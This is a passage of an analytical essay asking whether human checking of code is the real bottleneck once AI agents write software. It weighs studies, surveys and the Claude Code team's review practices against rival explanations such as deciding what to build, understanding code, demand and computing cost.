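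By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which could mean it doesn't cover these tests.

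## Is something other than checking the real limit?

A shortage of checking is only one possible reason why finished software has grown less than code. Teams may also be slow to decide what to build, understand what their agents have built, or find people who want it, and the agents' computing may cost too much. Each of these problems could leave a similar gap, so to tell them apart, it helps to ask what would happen if a team could review code twice as fast without missing more bugs.

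| If the main limit is | Faster review should | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Raise releases, and use of the software | Nothing else, until another limit takes over |
| Deciding what to build | Raise merges, but few of the extra features would be useful | Better knowledge of users |
| Understanding | Raise merges at first, while later repairs and changes get slower | Smaller, more readable changes |
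| Demand | Raise releases but not use | Users with more time or more unmet needs |
| Computing | Change little, because reviewers are already waiting for agents | Cheaper or faster models |

### Deciding what to build

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. They argue that AI has shortened the execution and left the other two largely unchanged. They also argue that writing code was never the bottleneck, citing a 2019 paper that summarizes studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding.

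That range is too wide to settle the question. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make delivery 1.10 times as fast if coding took 9% of the time, and 2.56 times as fast if it took 61%. According to Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, writing and implementing code used to be the slowest and most expensive stage, but Anthropic sells a tool for that stage and so has an interest in making it look large.

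Narayanan and Kapoor only partly disagree that checking is the real limit. They name three bottlenecks: deciding what to build, understanding the code and the business, and verifying the result and answering for it. They support their argument with the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which releases grew far less than code, but slow decisions and slow checks would both produce that pattern.

The projects that rebuilt existing programs don't separate the two explanations either. GCC and the original games gave agents a way to check their work, but they also specified what to build. Thariq Shihipar, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, makes a similar point in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). He now favours rewriting old programs, which engineers long considered a classic mistake, because the existing code is a specification that may not be recorded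 anywhere else.

A better test would compare tasks where it's easy to decide what to build but hard to check the result with tasks where deciding is hard and checking is easy. The rule "Nobody may export rows they aren't allowed to see" can be stated in one sentence but takes a lot of work to verify. Choosing which of twenty requested features to build first is hard, even if tests could easily check each one. If agents speed up the easy-to-check tasks much more than the hard-to-check ones, checking is probably the tighter limit. None of the three productivity studies sorted tasks this way.

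Faster coding also changes how people make product decisions. Cat Wu, Shihipar's colleague, told Willison that product managers used to spend six months consulting customers and other teams before anyone wrote code. Wu says that going from an idea to a working feature once took six to twelve months and now takes perhaps a week. The team now builds a feature, gives it to Anthropic's staff, and releases it only if enough of them keep using it. Wu saw no need for a feature that controls a laptop session from a phone, but many users loved it.

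This suggests that trying things out can replace some of the slow deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, that decision stops giving a company an advantage, and people move up to harder ones. They may be right, but their claim is hard to test because any decision that becomes fast stops counting. Catalini and colleagues' definition of verification has the same weakness, since it leaves out every check a machine can do.

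Poor decisions about what to build can also look like slow review. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit told Kerner that product managers used to weed out weak ideas because engineers' time was expensive. "That gate is gone," he said, so everything piles up at review. Gill sells AI review, but if he is right, faster review would let through many features that nobody should have built. Slow decisions alone would shorten the review queue, because reviewers would run out of work, but Chen and Stratton found that changes wait longer for a reviewer after firms adopt agents.

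### Can people answer for code they haven't read?

In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher says he thinks the limit is people's ability to take responsibility. He starts from the growing backlog of unreviewed code. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. A project can slow the flow, as Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, or it can have machines review the code. But Ronacher argues that machines can't be accountable, so people still have to understand what the machines produce.

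On this account, a perfect AI reviewer would clear the review queue and ensure the code was correct, but nobody at the company would know how to change the code or explain an outage. These problems would appear months after the merge.

Experiments confirm that people understand code less well when AI writes it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and developers three short Java tasks. Each participant did one by hand and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each program and asked the participants to find them.

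| Code being searched | Faults found | Average time per fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, while participants spent only half a minute longer searching the code it had helped to write. But each task needed only a single method, so the results are a poor guide to work on a system with a million lines.

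In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its users did only slightly better than the others, although they had started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the rest on the programming tasks (89% against 69%) but lower on a recall test straight afterwards (41% against 53%).

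These students had to work without an agent in the second part, but an engineer can usually ask the agent to make the next change too. So the experiments show that understanding falls, but not that this holds back a team that keeps using agents.

The evidence from companies is weaker. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, a company that makes debugging tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the 300 engineering leaders surveyed worked at large companies with complex, critical software. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their teams fully understand it. They said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and 79% said releases were no faster than before AI. These are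 managers' estimates, and debugging already took up a lot of developers' time before agents. Undo also benefits if companies see debugging as the problem.

Responsibility may require less understanding than Ronacher suggests. He points out that in the textile industry, responsibility passed from the individual weaver to the factory, which replaced bad cloth. A software company can likewise take responsibility for code that nobody has read if it can detect failures, repair them and compensate the people affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental picture of its code base, but that was probably true of most large programs long before AI.

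How much of the code someone needs to understand depends on how serious a failure would be. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (2026), an essay by a developer, describes a seemingly simple feature for which AI generated 50,000 lines of code. The developer thought the risk of an outage was too great to release that code unread, but often doesn't read code that only controls how a page looks. Agents can also explain code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite records of open-source developers' sessions with agents, in which the most common aim was to understand existing code (19%), ahead of generating new code (13%).

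### Does anyone want more software?

The flat use of new apps in Demirer and colleagues' data fits a limit on demand better than it fits a shortage of checking.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for code is "nowhere near" any ceiling. They expect people to buy much more software as it gets cheaper, and point out that the number of programmers in the United States has grown from almost none around 1950 to millions. They also say people now make small one-off tools that weren't worth making before. Most of these wouldn't appear in app-store figures. People have only so many hours a day for their phones, but we can infer little from that about whether a hospital or a factory has enough software.

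Weak demand seems a stronger explanation for consumer apps than for the business software in Chen and Stratton's study, but slow adoption inside companies could still matter because staff have to learn each new tool. Wu's team can detect weak demand unusually clearly, since a feature that passes every test may still not ship if colleagues stop using it. Faster review would let the team try more features but wouldn't make colleagues use them. However, weak demand doesn't easily explain why pull requests wait longer for a reviewer.

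### Computing cost and waiting time

Computing does not seem to be the main limit. If it were, cheaper or faster models would increase finished work without extra reviewers. The company that tried to double its output had unlimited AI tools but still struggled to find enough human attention for its pull requests. According to the essay about the 50,000 lines, a developer can spend thousands of dollars in a day generating code, but the code means nothing until somebody is sure it works.

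Changes wait an average of 20 minutes for Anthropic's AI reviewer, which is also short compared with the days that some wait for people. Computing may matter more once agents do most of the checking. InfoQ reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. At $20 a review, roughly what Anthropic charges customers, fifty rounds would cost $1,000. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026). Here the computing bill is part of the cost of checking, so it hardly counts as a separate bottleneck.

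### How far does "validation" stretch?

Someone who believes checking is the bottleneck could reply that several of these rivals are validation, which is a kind of checking. This is a good reply for some of the work of deciding. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that agents need enough specification to make correctness checkable, which makes writing the specification the first step in checking. Anthropic is validating a feature when it measures whether its staff keep using it. Weber was doing the same when she found that her students couldn't use a report that matched its specification.

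Checking compares something with a standard, and a lot of other software work doesn't. A company choosing between an export button and a chart editor has nothing to check yet. An engineer who studies a system to change it may already know that it works. A useful, well-tested product may sell badly because potential customers are happy with what they have. If all of this counts as checking, the claim that checking is the bottleneck can't be false. It also leads to bad advice, because a better reviewer won't help a team that is building the wrong product.

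### Will better models remove the bottleneck?

Another objection is that checking is the limit now but won't remain so. Newer models may write code that needs less review, and they can do more of the reviewing. Anthropic's models quickly got better at finding bugs in 2026, as measured by Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

The most encouraging evidence from the second half of 2026 comes from the Claude Code team. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that verification, code review and security became the team's bottlenecks once agents wrote the code. In July, Wu told Willison that AI alone now reviews some changes to the outer parts of the product, while people still review critical changes to the core. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to an evaluation suite for the AI reviewer to make sure later versions catch it.

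*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that from June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. An automatic classifier decides whether each change needs approval from two people, one or none.

This is progress, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the team was also improving its review process. The total number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, there were 20% more reverts. The mix of changes may also have shifted toward small, safe fixes, which would lower the reverted share even if the riskier changes were no better than before. Claude Tag, an agent that works in the team's chat channels and can fix reported bugs without anyone starting it, was already landing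 65% of the product engineers' pull requests in July.

Growing volume can also cancel out the time saved on each change. Wang and colleagues say that Anthropic's main code base grew from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. To keep total human review time steady, the time per change would have to fall by more than 90%. Slightly cleaner code won't save that much time, so most changes would have to go through without a person reading them.

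AI reviewers may not be ready for that. The developer who writes as paddo looked at 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that had already passed Claude's review. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then accepted as real. One of these bugs let a user read another user's files. However, twelve of the 29 cases came from a single large pull request, some of the bugs may have been introduced between the two reviews, and a second review by Claude might have found some of them too.

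Outside Anthropic, the software company Intercom has had good results from letting AI approve changes, according to Scott's *Intercom AI approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts*. But if AI approves mainly the simple changes, those would probably ship faster and fail less often anyway.

Broader evidence doesn't yet show the burden of review falling. Chen and Stratton's data, which run to August 2026, still show longer waits for review after firms adopt agents. In the November survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, 38% of respondents said review had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, and 25% said it had sped up. Smith (2026) called the queue of pull requests "the new constraint" in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* in late November, when Anthropic launched another set of review agents. None of these sources compares newer models with older ones, so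 review could be getting easier at the firms with the best tools while the average firm falls behind.

Better models might also move the bottleneck again. Ronacher describes how faster weaving in Britain made yarn scarce, and faster spinning then strained the supply of fibre. If AI reviewers become good enough to work alone, the obvious next limits are deciding what to build and understanding it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep people accountable for what software does. Some human checking may therefore remain even after it is no longer technically necessary.
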